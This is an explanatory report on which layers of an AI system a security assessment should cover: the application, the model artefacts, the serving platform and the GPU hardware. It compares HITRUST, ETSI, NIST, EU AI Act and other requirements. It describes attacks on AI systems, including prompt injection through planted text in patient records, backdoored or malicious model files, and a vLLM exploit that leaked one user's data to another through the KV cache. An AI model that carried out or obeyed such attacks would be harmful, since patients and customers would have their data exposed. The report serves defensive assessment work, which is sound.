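# Which Layers of an AI System a Security Assessment Must Cover: The Model, the AI Platform and Specialised AI Compute

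## What a security assessment examines and what AI adds to a system

A security assessment checks whether a stated set of systems meets a stated list of security requirements. An organisation can assess itself or bring in an outside assessor. Software buyers, such as hospitals, often want to see the result before they hand over sensitive data. Assessors traditionally examine servers, networks, user accounts, data centres and the working habits of staff. A product that uses AI adds a model, the software that trains and runs it, and often specialised chips, so whoever plans the assessment has to decide which of these to examine.

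### From requirement to certificate

The scope of an assessment is the set of systems, sites, software and suppliers that it covers. Assessors do not look outside the scope, so a buyer learns nothing from a good result about a machine that is not in it. They assess what is in scope against a requirement set, a published list of security requirements.

In *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives detailed procedures for assessing companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Assessors prepare, write a plan, carry it out, then analyse and report their findings. To make checking manageable, the procedures split each requirement into short statements. For example, the requirement on privileged accounts, which let an administrator change a system,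 is split into three: the organisation has defined who may hold such an account, nobody else holds one, and holders use an ordinary account for ordinary tasks.

For each statement, assessors read the access policy, the audit records and the system-generated list of privileged accounts, check the configuration settings, and interview the administrators. They may also test the mechanism by operating it under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. They then record a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second finding also applies when they could not get enough information to decide, which matters for AI because much of the system may belong to a supplier who will not let them inspect it.

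Schemes use their findings differently. HITRUST, a US organisation whose certification scheme is common in healthcare, has a rubric for scoring the maturity of each control (a technical or procedural safeguard). Other assessments end in a report or a certificate, and a certificate can cover less than buyers assume. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, says that conforming to its standard ISO/IEC 27001 means having a system for managing risks to the data that a company owns or handles. Even so, a competent attacker might break into one of the company's servers. NIST warned in the draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) against treating control assessments as checklists with simple pass/fail results.

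A security assessment is broader than a penetration test, though people sometimes confuse the two. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes penetration testing as imitating real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. Testers usually look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. The work takes a lot of labour and skill, and it can damage the system. Its result can serve as evidence in an assessment, but a failed break-in does not show that the company closes the accounts of departing staff or keeps usable backups.

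Evaluating what a model can do is different from assessing its security. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as summarising a medical record or finding a flaw in a program, and measure how well it performs. A model can do well on these tasks while its files sit on a server that anyone can read. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, point out that providers promise their models will refuse certain requests and that users try to get around those refusals, which makes the model's behaviour a security matter too. Their survey of research on hosted models leaves out factual errors that no adversary caused. By the same distinction, a hospital summary that omits an allergy is a security problem if somebody planted text in the record to cause the omission, and a model quality problem if the model made a mistake without interference.

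### The general IT scope

A security assessment covers the general IT scope whether or not the system uses AI. HITRUST itemises this scope more fully than most. The core is the application, its operating system and database, the networks it runs on and the buildings that house it. The supporting parts are staff laptops and phones, portable storage, wireless equipment, login systems, backup tools, and the hypervisors that divide one physical machine into several virtual ones. Under HITRUST's rules, a company that puts an application in scope must also include its database and any private network directly connected to the application.

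ISO/IEC 27001 covers similar topics under the headings of people, policies and technology. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) catalogues controls in 20 families, including access control, staff training, physical protection and supply-chain risk.

A standard security assessment already covers much of an AI system. The machine that holds the accelerators is a server, the model is a set of files on a disk, and the key that lets an application call the model is a credential. An assessor with no knowledge of machine learning would still ask who can log in to that server and when it was last patched.

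### One request, from the application to the chip and back

Suppose a doctor clicks a button to get a summary of a patient's notes. An attacker might want to steal or alter something along the way, or to stop the service. Security specialists traditionally call these attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The request begins in the AI application, the software that sends inputs to a model and handles its outputs. The application assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the doctor's request, the notes, and perhaps documents it has looked up. An attacker here could steal the notes or the system prompt. An attacker may also be able to alter the result without breaking in, by planting a sentence in a referral letter that reaches the model with the rest of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues stress that current models have no point where software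 could enforce a boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's input and outside text, since all three arrive as tokens (words or pieces of words) in one sequence.

The prompt then goes to an interface that checks who is calling, limits how often they may call, and counts tokens for billing. An attacker with a valid account can extract information about the model or its training data through many queries, or use up the quota.

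The serving software sits behind the interface and is part of the AI platform, the software and services that train, store, tune and serve models. According to *BlockJack* (2026), a paper on attacks against such software, requests normally wait in a queue, a scheduler picks some of them, workers run the model, and the provider returns the output. The server works on many requests together to keep the hardware busy. For each one, it keeps intermediate results in a KV cache so that the model need not process the whole text again for every new token. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains that this cache is a bottleneck because it grows with every token and has to fit in the accelerator's own fast memory, which is small. When the memory is full, the server drops some requests and has to recompute their caches later.

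Sharing of this kind gives an attacker openings that a program serving one customer would not. Differences in response time can reveal what another customer has sent. A bookkeeping error can attach one customer's cache to another's request, and a flood of long prompts can slow the service for everyone. The software also changes quickly. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts about 7,500 changes in one year to vLLM, a widely used serving program, and 31 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in it. The version in use several months after an assessment may therefore differ considerably from the one assessed.

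The workers run the model. Model artefacts are the files that make up the model or are used to produce it: the weights (the numbers it learned in training), the configuration, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the training and tuning data, and the system prompts. An attacker can steal the model by copying the weights, or alter them to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. The file format is also a danger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, describes packaged models that run malicious code when a user loads the file. Deleting or corrupting the weights stops the service until the operator restores a clean copy.

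The model's arithmetic runs on specialised AI compute, meaning accelerators such as graphics processing units (GPUs) together with their memory, firmware, drivers, interconnects and host machines. Shi and colleagues report that the ordinary processor mostly schedules the work and does not inspect the content, while most of the private data sits in GPU memory during serving. A spy therefore has good reason to target that memory. A fault in the computation could change an answer, and a faulty driver or firmware update could take the accelerator out of use.

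The answer's tokens travel back through the serving software and the interface to the application, which shows the doctor a summary. If the application lets the model trigger actions, such as ordering a test, an altered output can cause the application to order the wrong test.

### Four products of one company

Imagine a company that sells software to hospitals and has four products.

Deployment A summarises patient notes by calling another firm's generative model over an API, an interface through which one program uses another. The company writes the application and the system prompt, decides which notes to send, and buys everything else. According to Zhou and colleagues, the provider in this arrangement can see every prompt and output, while the customer can judge what it received only by what the API returns. Several of the 50 defences they evaluated use cryptography or special hardware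 to protect a customer from its provider, but a customer cannot adopt these without the provider's cooperation. Few buyers seem to know much about the layers they buy. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal, a British innovation company, and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. Only 18 people answered the survey behind the workshop, so the figure is no more than an impression from practitioners.

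Deployment B does the same job with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The company has tuned it on patient notes and runs it on rented GPUs. It controls the tuned weights and operates the serving software, though other people wrote that software and trained the original model. The owner of the data centre controls the physical machines. The tuned weights are sensitive because the model may reveal what it learned from the notes. Amazon Web Services' *AI Security Scoping Matrix* notes that such models have no access control over the data inside them, and advises customers to classify a tuned model at the highest sensitivity of anything in its training data. An assessor who sees only a large binary file could easily miss that it needs the same care as a medical record. If a patient later asks for their data to be deleted, the only fully effective remedy is to remove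 the record from the training data and train the model again.

Deployment C predicts which patients will need readmission. The company trained the model on its own machines and keeps the weights confidential because competitors would want them. It controls the training data, the weights and the platform's daily operation, but it buys chips, firmware and drivers from manufacturers and uses programming libraries that outside developers maintain. A small predictor that works on tables of admissions may not need accelerators, in which case there is little specialised hardware to assess.

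Deployment D calculates drug doses by fixed rules. It has no model, no AI platform and no accelerators. A wrong dose could kill someone, so D needs strict protection. The parts that need it are program code, a table of rules and a database, which the general IT scope covers. D is the control case, so any requirement that makes sense only for AI should not apply to it.

| Part of the system | A: model over an API | B: tuned model on rented GPUs | C: own predictive model | D: fixed rules |
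|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Controls | Controls | Controls | Controls |
| Model artefacts | Writes the system prompt, buys the rest | Controls tuning data and tuned weights, downloads the original model | Controls | None |
| AI platform | Buys | Operates, with software by others | Operates, with libraries by others | None |
| Specialised AI compute | Buys as part of the service | Rents | Owns any it needs, buys chips, firmware and drivers | None |

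AWS sorts uses of AI in much the same way, by how much of the model and its data the customer owns, and its example of a tuned model summarises patient records. Its scale does not account for who owns the hardware. The company must protect a model in both B and C, but in B that protection depends partly on the hardware's owner. How far assessors may rely on that owner's certificate is a question of inheritance, the reuse of a supplier's assessed result.

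### Where ordinary requirements might fall short

There is a reasonable case for leaving the requirements largely unchanged. In *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from its project on AI security, NIST holds that organisations can manage risks to AI systems with methods similar to those for any software. The project is writing overlays, which are selections of controls from a general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. In its draft outline for predictive AI, the kind in deployment C, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already has an ordinary baseline of controls. Much of what the draft adds is explanation. For instance, it keeps the rule of least privilege and notes that the rule applies to models and data pipelines as well as to people. The project's current page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (the name changed after an executive order in September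 2026), gives training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as examples of the components that need such attention. On hardware, the Australian Cyber Security Centre judges that most risks mirror those of conventional systems, and that accelerators add drivers, firmware and related components that an attacker could target.

Shi and colleagues used a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to run their own code inside it, and replaced the function that looks up which blocks of cache belong to which request. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, then each sent a greeting with their own name, and both got back a reply addressed to Alice. Her data had leaked to Bob inside the GPU, where, the researchers argue, traditional security mechanisms would not detect it. But they got in through an ordinary software flaw, which a company that met an ordinary requirement to install updates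 would have closed. The experiment therefore gives a little support both to those who want a wider assessment and to those who think ordinary IT requirements are enough. To justify a wider scope, evidence has to come from systems whose patches, accounts and networks are all in order, and it has to show which of the added parts can fail while the system meets every ordinary IT requirement.

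## How published requirement sets draw the scope

Regulators, standards bodies and certification companies have published several sets of security requirements for AI, and each publisher had to decide what an assessment should cover. Their choices show what experts agree on, but it takes experiments or incident records to establish whether the controls stop attackers. For its AI security specification (2024), for example, HITRUST compared 21 publications that recommend safeguards and 22 that describe threats, and interviewed some of the publications' writers. It treated a threat as serious if many of the publications discussed it at length.

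### HITRUST's three layers

HITRUST adds the model, the AI platform and any specialised AI compute to the general IT scope. It divides an AI system into usage, application and platform layers.

The usage layer is where people work with the AI, for example when the doctor reads a summary. The application layer is the software that collects the doctor's request and displays the answer. It also includes the plugins and agents that let a model operate other software, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The platform layer, as HITRUST defines it, contains the trained model, the software that serves it, the tools engineers use to build it, any tuning by the platform's provider, and the accelerators.

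The layers follow Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI and R. Diver's 2024 book *Guardians of AI*. Microsoft designed its model to show cloud customers which security tasks it handles and which it leaves to them. Microsoft handles most of the tasks when the customer buys a finished assistant, and far fewer when the customer runs its own AI model on rented machines. HITRUST uses the same layers to decide what an assessor examines.

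HITRUST assesses the application and platform layers but not usage. It planned to put rules for employees who use AI, such as training and acceptable-use policies, in version 12 of its general framework, which it expected in the second half of 2025.

Two of HITRUST's examples place the boundary at whether a company's software connects to a model. In the first, a company sells a tool that sends online reviews to OpenAI's GPT-4o and turns the response into a report. The company can get the certificate because its software calls a model, even though it has never trained or tuned one. In the second, employees of a job board upload CVs to a chatbot by hand, with a set of standard prompts. The job board cannot get the certificate because no code connects it to the chatbot. By the same rule, deployment A is in scope, but a hospital whose nurses paste patient notes into a chatbot has no AI system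 for HITRUST to certify. Patient notes leave the hospital in both cases, so a buyer worried about staff pasting them into a chatbot has to ask about staff rules separately.

HITRUST otherwise defines AI broadly enough to include programs that follow fixed rules, such as prescription dosing calculators. Even deployment D would therefore count as an AI system, though with fewer requirements.

The 13 threats behind the specification help to explain what is in it. Most of them, such as prompt injection (instructions planted in a model's input), poisoned training data and theft of the model, need an attacker. Confabulation, in which a language model confidently states something false, does not, but HITRUST includes it as a failure of integrity, whereas Zhou and colleagues left such errors out. None of the 13 is an attack on an accelerator's memory, firmware or drivers. The nearest is denial of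 service, where an attacker floods the system with requests or gives the model a task that takes a lot of computation.

HITRUST also deliberately left safeguards against general threats out of its AI requirements because its ordinary assessment already covered those threats. One example is source code leaking from a badly configured repository.

### What the 44 requirements concern

The specification has up to 44 requirements, and under each one HITRUST lists the parts of the system it concerns. For example, HITRUST lists the model, the datasets and the tuning data under the requirement to encrypt stored files, but only the model under the requirement to approve changes to a model.

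The table counts these labels for 43 of the requirements, omitting the one on identifying legal obligations for developing and deploying AI. Most requirements concern several parts, so the counts add up to more than 43. The last column shows which parts HITRUST marks as considered in the ordinary assessment that it attached the AI assessment to.

| Part of the system | Requirements that name it | Marked as considered in the ordinary assessment |
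|---|---|---|
| Datasets and data pipelines | 16 | No |
| The model | 15 | No |
| The application's AI safety and security systems, such as input filters | 13 | No |
| Plugins and agents | 12 | No |
| The model's own safety and security systems | 11 | No |
| Model engineering environment and pipeline | 11 | No |
| The deployed application | 10 | Yes |
| The AI platform and its APIs | 10 | Yes |
| Model tuning and its data | 9 | No |
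| RAG and its data sources | 8 | No |
| AI compute infrastructure | 3 | Yes |
| The application's supporting IT infrastructure | 3 | Yes |
| Model-serving infrastructure and APIs | 1 | No |
| Model-level configuration | 1 | No |
| No particular part | 7 | Not applicable |

Of the 123 labels, 26 have the mark. These are all the labels for the application, its IT infrastructure, the AI platform and the compute. HITRUST evidently expected the ordinary assessment to cover much of those four parts. The AI requirements concentrate on the model, the data, and the safeguards around prompts and answers.

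Three requirements mention compute. One requires the company to evaluate the security of its commercial suppliers, including suppliers of computing infrastructure, when it first engages them and routinely afterwards. Another requires it to set out its AI security requirements in its agreements with them. An assessor checks both by reading a sample of supplier files and contracts. In deployment B, the assessor would read the company's evaluation of the firm that rents out the GPUs. Neither requirement calls for checking the GPU's driver version or how the firm clears GPU memory between customers.

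The third requirement is about backups. HITRUST labels it as concerning compute, but none of the items to back up is specific to the hardware. They are datasets, code, models, plugins and agents, configurations and the documents used for RAG.

The labels can also be incomplete. HITRUST requires documentation of the computing resources that a system needs, but this requirement has no compute label. It also requires a new security test before the company moves to a different AI platform or makes a large change to the supporting infrastructure, but that requirement isn't labelled with any part of the system. The counts are therefore a rough guide, but the wording of the requirements supports them, since none of the 43 sets a condition for accelerator memory, firmware, drivers or interconnects.

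The requirements also rarely name the software that serves the model. Only one is labelled for model-serving infrastructure, and it is to record which dataset and pipeline settings produced which model. The ten labels for the AI platform and its APIs presumably include serving software too, but all ten have the mark that refers the assessor to the ordinary assessment.

Much of what HITRUST requires for the model and its data would look familiar to an IT assessor, though an assessor without these requirements might overlook the files they cover. The company must restrict who can open or change the model files, check digital signatures or hashes on models it downloads, track versions, make backups, and look for suspicious changes at least once a month.

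A smaller group has no obvious counterpart in ordinary IT:

- The company checks training data for planted samples before it uses them.
- If it makes a predictive model, it considers whether to train the model on deliberately misleading examples so that the model resists them later.
- If the model or its data is confidential, it makes the outputs less precise. Exact confidence scores can help an attacker to reconstruct training data or to refine an attack.

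An assessor needs some knowledge of machine learning to judge whether a company has done these things well. A working group of outside assessors convened by HITRUST recommended that every assessment team have that knowledge. It did not recommend any professional qualification in AI, because the field was too new.

The seven requirements that aren't tied to a specific part of the AI system concern the whole organisation. They cover finding threats, modelling them, testing against them, assigning responsibilities, extending written policies to AI, training staff and preparing for incidents. In principle they apply to every layer, but in practice their coverage depends on which threats the company writes down. A company that takes its threats from HITRUST's list of 13 may never examine the accelerator.

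### One assessment or two

In 2024 a company could get HITRUST's AI certificate only by adding the AI requirements to one of three general HITRUST assessments, called e1, i1 and r2. HITRUST argued that nobody can give meaningful assurance about AI security without also considering the technology that delivers the AI, such as the application, the cloud services behind it and the data centre where those services run. It also argued that because AI adds new threats to the traditional ones, an AI assessment should add to an assessment of the whole IT system.

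The position changed in May 2026 with HITRUST's post *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition*. Companies can now buy the AI certificate separately, and they can still combine it with a general assessment. HITRUST's *How robust is your AI assurance?* describes both options.

In the post, HITRUST argues that companies adopt AI at different speeds and that some already need to answer customers' questions about it. A separate certificate gives those companies a more direct way to answer. It also lets buyers who might previously have accepted a general security report or an AI policy ask whether anyone has assessed the AI system itself.

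HITRUST does not explain in the post which supporting layers the standalone assessment still tests. It names "supporting infrastructure" among the things AI security assurance should evaluate, which suggests some of it stays in scope. But it gives no rule for databases, networks or data centres, and it does not explain what happens to the four parts it used to mark as considered in the ordinary assessment. A buyer who receives a standalone certificate would have to ask the vendor what the assessor examined.

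The case for keeping the two together is strong, and much of it comes from HITRUST's own requirements, many of which rely on general policies. For example, the company must encrypt its model files as strongly as its encryption policy requires and manage backups according to its backup policy. An assessor with only the AI list could confirm that the company follows those policies without judging whether they are adequate.

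Another gap is that none of the 43 requirements sets a deadline for installing security updates. Unless HITRUST has put an ordinary rule on updates into the standalone version, a company could meet every AI requirement and still run an unpatched serving program like the one in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. HITRUST does require the company to inspect software packages for vulnerabilities before use, which would catch a flaw that was already public when the company downloaded the program. If the flaw became public a month later, the annual security test might find it, but by then attackers could have had months to use it.

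Under the 2024 arrangement, the AI certificate expired together with the general one, after one year with an e1 or i1 and after two years with an r2. A buyer could therefore assume that an assessor had looked at the servers and the model in the same period. With two separate certificates, the one for the servers may be much older than the one for the model.

The main argument for a separate certificate is that it takes less effort than a combined assessment. The e1 has 44 requirements and the i1 has 182, so a combined assessment could involve as many as 88 or 226 respectively. Suppose the company that sells deployment C already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, or a recent report from another scheme, covering the machines on which it trains and runs the model. Its customers would learn little from a second assessment of the same servers, and the money might be better spent on examining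 the training data more closely.

That argument works only if the other assessment covers the same machines. An ISO certificate for the company's head office would not cover the rented GPU hosts in deployment B. The standalone certificate therefore seems reasonable for a company with a current general assessment of the same systems, and a poor choice for a company without one. HITRUST's decision to sell the certificate separately does not refute HITRUST's 2024 argument.

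### How other documents divide the system

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published its *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* in 2023, and HITRUST consulted it when compiling its list of threats. The framework's bottom layer is ordinary IT security for any environment where an organisation develops or runs AI. The middle layer covers AI-specific security issues, such as attacks on training data. The top layer adds practices for individual sectors, including health. ENISA's layers are sets of good practices, so they do not correspond to HITRUST's, which are parts of a system. A GPU host would fall under ENISA's bottom layer because it is a server.

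ETSI, a European standards organisation, groups the 13 principles of its standard EN 304 223 by stage of the system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principle on infrastructure deals mainly with access to APIs, models, data and processing pipelines, and with separate environments for development work. ETSI covers AI hardware in another document, TS 104 033.

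A list that follows the life cycle can cover risks that a list of parts misses. EN 304 223 has a principle on disposing of data and models, but none of the 43 HITRUST requirements covers disposal. This could matter in deployment B, because copies of the tuned weights, which are as sensitive as the patient notes, may remain on the rental firm's disks after the company stops renting its GPUs.

The AI Controls Matrix, whose version 1.1 appeared in June 2026, grew out of a catalogue of controls for cloud services. The first version, from 2025, had 243 controls in 18 domains. Seventeen domains came from the cloud catalogue and one, on model security, was new, so the matrix covers general IT and AI in the same list.

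The Cloud Security Alliance writes separate audit guidance for each kind of organisation in the supply chain. *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells the auditor to check that the provider's own audits cover the training, validation, deployment and updating of models. For the control on legal and contractual compliance, *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* includes the licence terms of the underlying models, while *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tells the auditor to check whether the liability terms in contracts with AI vendors are clear. The Alliance has in effect divided the system by who can produce the evidence. This division is useful in deployment A, where the company can produce its contracts but not the model.

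NIST's overlays likewise draw general and AI security from one list, the SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST plans overlays for several uses of AI, including assistants and agents, and one for developers. The project is still at an early stage. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, the annotated outline for predictive AI, which it opened for comment until mid-February. The project's page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists no fuller draft.

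The project's new name comes from an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays' subject has not changed, and older documents keep their titles. The project currently offers assessors an outline for one kind of system.

Unlike all of these, the EU AI Act is law. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, the category subject to most of the Act's obligations. Providers must make these systems resilient to attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A recital, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, adds that providers should take the underlying IT infrastructure into account where appropriate. If deployment C counted as high-risk, its provider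 would be legally required to defend the training data and the model, but would have some room to argue about how much of the infrastructure was relevant.

The Act as passed in 2024 set Article 15 to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the text in force before planning around any of these dates.

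Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the largest models. These providers must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cybersecurity threats. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce it from August 2026. Article 55 would not cover the hospital software company, but it might cover the company's supplier in deployment A. The law would then require the supplier to protect machines that the company's own assessor never sees.

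| Document | What it divides | Place of general IT | Place of hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA's framework | Security practices: general, AI-specific, sectoral | Bottom layer | Under general IT | Published 2023 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The system's life, in five stages | Partly, under the infrastructure principle | Separate document, TS 104 033 | Published standard |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls by domain, with guidance by type of organisation | In the same catalogue | Under the general cloud domains | Version 1.1, June 2026 |
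| NIST's overlays | Controls by type of AI use | In the same catalogue | Under the general controls | Concept paper and one outline |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Threats to high-risk systems | In a recital, where appropriate | Not named separately | As passed, August 2026 or 2027; postponement proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The model and its physical infrastructure | Partly, as infrastructure | Named in the duty | Applies since August 2025 |

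### Where they agree, and what "platform" means

All of these publishers treat the model and its data as things to protect in their own right. They also connect AI security to ordinary security by putting both in one catalogue, adding AI requirements to a general security foundation, or mentioning the infrastructure in a recital. HITRUST's standalone certificate may be an exception, depending on its rules.

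The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests, because the publishers drew on one another's work. HITRUST used ENISA's work, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and guidelines for secure AI development that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in 2023. NIST is using a later edition of the same taxonomy for its overlays. EN 304 223 is based on a British code of practice, which built on the 2023 guidelines. If those early documents understated a threat, the later ones could easily have repeated the mistake.

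Such a mistake is most likely in hardware. Most of the documents leave accelerators to controls written for servers in general. Article 55 explicitly mentions physical infrastructure but requires only an "adequate" level of protection and lists no measures. Either accelerators need little protection beyond what a good server gets, or the documents were written with more knowledge of models than of chips. The documents do not show which explanation is right.

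Anyone who combines them also has to watch the word "platform". HITRUST alone uses it in several ways:

- Its platform layer includes the model and the accelerators.
- In its labels, the AI platform and its APIs are one part of the system, while the model, the engineering environment and the compute are others.
- Its glossary borrows a definition from the software company Red Hat, in which an AI platform is a collection of technologies for developing, training and running models, something like a workbench.
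- It also calls the general IT system under assessment an "IT platform".

ETSI's "AI computing platform" includes the hardware as well as the software on it.

The difference could decide what an assessor examines in deployment B. Suppose the company tells a hospital that its certificate covers "the AI platform". HITRUST's definition of the platform layer includes the rented GPUs, but its labels treat them as a separate item. If the certificate follows the labels, the hospital might be relying on an assessment that stopped at the serving software. The company can avoid the confusion by listing the items in its scope statement: the serving program and its version, the tuned weights, the GPU hosts, and the drivers and firmware on them.

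## Requirements written for AI hardware and the software on it

Most sets of requirements cover accelerators only through the controls for ordinary servers. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) addresses them directly. It covers AI machines in data centres and in edge computing, where the machine is close to the people or equipment that use it, for example in a hospital's own server room. ETSI wrote it for the designers of such machines, so it contains no test methods for assessors.

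### What the platform consists of

ETSI divides the AI computing platform into three layers:

- The hardware layer contains ordinary processors, accelerators, memory, disks and network cards.
- The basic software layer contains the programs that manage the hardware directly, such as the operating system, the accelerator's drivers and libraries, hypervisors, and the container engines that keep programs apart on one machine.
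- The application-enabling layer contains frameworks for building and running models, such as PyTorch, along with development kits and management tools. A serving program like vLLM would presumably belong here.

Models, datasets and training scripts sit on the platform but are not part of it. ETSI calls them AI assets, and the platform must protect them as well as itself.

The threats come from an earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (ETSI, 2023), which lists 16 threats to the platform and 21 to the assets on it. The list covers the hardware in more detail than HITRUST's 13 threats. For example, it includes attackers tampering with a device's firmware, getting in through a debugging port, copying a running model from memory, or using a rented virtual machine to attack another customer on the same server. ETSI reused the list unchanged in 2026.

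ETSI's documents use "shall" for what a platform must do to conform and "should" for recommendations. Several of the protections most specific to AI are only recommendations.

### Starting up with unaltered software

An attacker who alters a machine's firmware can control everything that starts after it, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove the attacker's code. ETSI therefore requires secure boot, in which the machine starts from a small piece of code that nobody can change. From that code up to the operating system, each piece of software checks the next one before running it.

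Secure boot often works with a hardware root of trust, a physically protected component that records a fingerprint, called a measurement, of each piece of software the machine starts. In remote attestation, the root of trust signs these measurements and sends them to a remote party, who compares them with the values for the approved software. A company that rents a GPU could use this to check that the machine started with the firmware its owner promised. Attestation would not reveal a flaw in the approved firmware.

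ETSI describes one root of trust for the host machine, usually on the motherboard, and another on the accelerator's own chip or board. Both descriptions are in a non-binding annex, where the drafters changed "shall" to "should" in March 2026, two months before publication. The binding clauses mention remote attestation only in an example. They require secure boot for the platform but do not specify whether the accelerator must check its own firmware. A manufacturer could argue that a server conforms if only the host checks its firmware, and an assessor would have to decide whether to accept that.

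Secure boot does not normally cover the model, because the weights are a file that the software loads later. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that a platform be able to verify a model's integrity before using it, so a conforming platform could check every piece of firmware and still load weights that somebody had swapped. HITRUST requires a check on downloaded models and so partly fills this gap. The two sets of requirements together cover more than either does alone.

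### Separating customers who share a machine

The platform must keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit. ETSI recommends that each tenant (a customer who shares a machine with others) manage its own encryption keys. Someone who stole one tenant's key could then read only that tenant's files.

ETSI also recommends tying decryption to designated hardware. The manufacturer sets a unique key in the chip at the factory, and the platform uses it to generate or protect the model's keys. Someone who copied the encrypted weights to another machine could not decrypt them there. This is most useful at the edge, where a model's owner may have little control over the building. In a large data centre it could be a nuisance, since the owner would have to authorise a replacement whenever a machine failed.

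Encrypting the model's files does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the accelerator needs them in a form it can use. Isolation between tenants on the accelerator is therefore mandatory. The platform must reserve each tenant's share for that tenant alone and stop tenants from exceeding their quotas. ETSI recommends enforcing isolation in hardware, with separate computing units and memory for each tenant, instead of having tenants take turns on the same ones. Software isolation fails if the driver or container software that enforces it has a flaw, and GPU container software has had serious flaws.

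The specification does not explicitly require the platform to clear an accelerator's memory before assigning the accelerator to the next tenant. An assessor could infer this requirement from the rule that other tenants must not have access, but would do better to ask about it directly.

Isolation between tenants also wouldn't have stopped the leak that Shi and colleagues produced, because Alice and Bob were both users of one serving program, which the accelerator would treat as a single tenant. If two hospitals use deployment B, data could leak between them in the same way, even on a GPU that isolates tenants perfectly.

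Attackers can also intercept prompts and weights on the link between the ordinary processor and the accelerator. ETSI recommends encrypting this link, isolating it, or both. This matters most for protected execution environments, which are areas of a processor and its memory that other software on the machine cannot read.

The annexes explain how to set up an environment that spans both processors. An administrator requests one, and the management software checks that the administrator has permission and that enough capacity is free. The host measures and sets up its half, then has the accelerator do the same. The accelerator sends back its measurement for the host to verify. If the security policy requires encryption, the host and accelerator establish a key for the link. From then on, only the environment's owner can use it. The administrators of the operating system and the hypervisor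 cannot access it, even though they can normally read almost anything on a machine.

In deployment B, this would protect patient notes from employees of the firm that rents out the GPUs. But the binding text requires only "secure and isolated environments" for processing AI assets and does not specify whether they must keep administrators out, so an ordinary virtual machine might conform. A requirement to keep administrators out would have limits too, since researchers have defeated some protected environments in the laboratory.

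ETSI suggests isolating prompts, data and the model's reasoning from each other, possibly with separate hardware channels, to prevent injection attacks. This recommendation looks doubtful because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, so separate channels would help only until the software joins them.

### Interrupted training, logs and bills of materials

A fault or an attack during a training run can waste computing the company has already paid for. A platform that trains models must be able to detect problems in chips, servers and the network, restore the training data and intermediate results, and resume the run. ETSI suggests keeping spare accelerators for this purpose. Recovery protects availability more than integrity, because the platform has to restore the run to the moment when the problem appeared. If an attacker had been quietly altering the training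 data for a week before that, the restored run would still contain the alterations.

The platform must also log events that concern AI assets. Examples from ETSI's 2023 report include someone changing a model's parameters, choosing a training dataset or deleting model files. The platform must keep unauthorised people out of the logs and limit what even administrators can do with them. ETSI recommends, but does not require, a way to prevent or detect changes to the logs, such as storing a hash of each entry. Without this protection, an intruder who got past the access rules could remove the traces of a stolen model.

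A model bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the training and test datasets and any pretrained model it started from. An investigator could use it to find every product that depends on a poisoned dataset. ETSI recommends that platforms offer a service that signs this information so that later changes can be detected. The signature can't prove that the information was true when the developer submitted it. A detailed list may also help attackers choose their methods, so ETSI advises restricting access to the sensitive entries.

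### What an assessor would have to add

An assessor could not test many of these requirements as written. For example, the platform should be resilient to denial-of-service attacks "under various conditions", but ETSI does not name the conditions or set a threshold. ETSI also describes the connections between the security components as "not directly visible and not testable". An assessor would have to split each requirement into checkable statements, as NIST's procedures do, and decide which machines to sample.

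CSAC's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025) gives an idea of what the tests could look like. CSAC is the Cyber Security Association of China, and the drafters included chip makers and cloud companies such as Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba Cloud. The standard took effect in May 2026 and has a test for every requirement:

- **Firmware updates:** The tester alters an update and tries to install it, then tries to install an older version. The chip must refuse both.
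- **Firmware recovery:** The tester cuts the power during an update. The chip must repair its firmware and start normally.
- **Root key:** The tester encrypts data with the key built into the chip, copies the result to another device and tries to decrypt it there.
- **Fault injection:** The tester disturbs the chip's voltage, frequency or temperature at least 10,000 times during start-up, looking for a way around secure boot.
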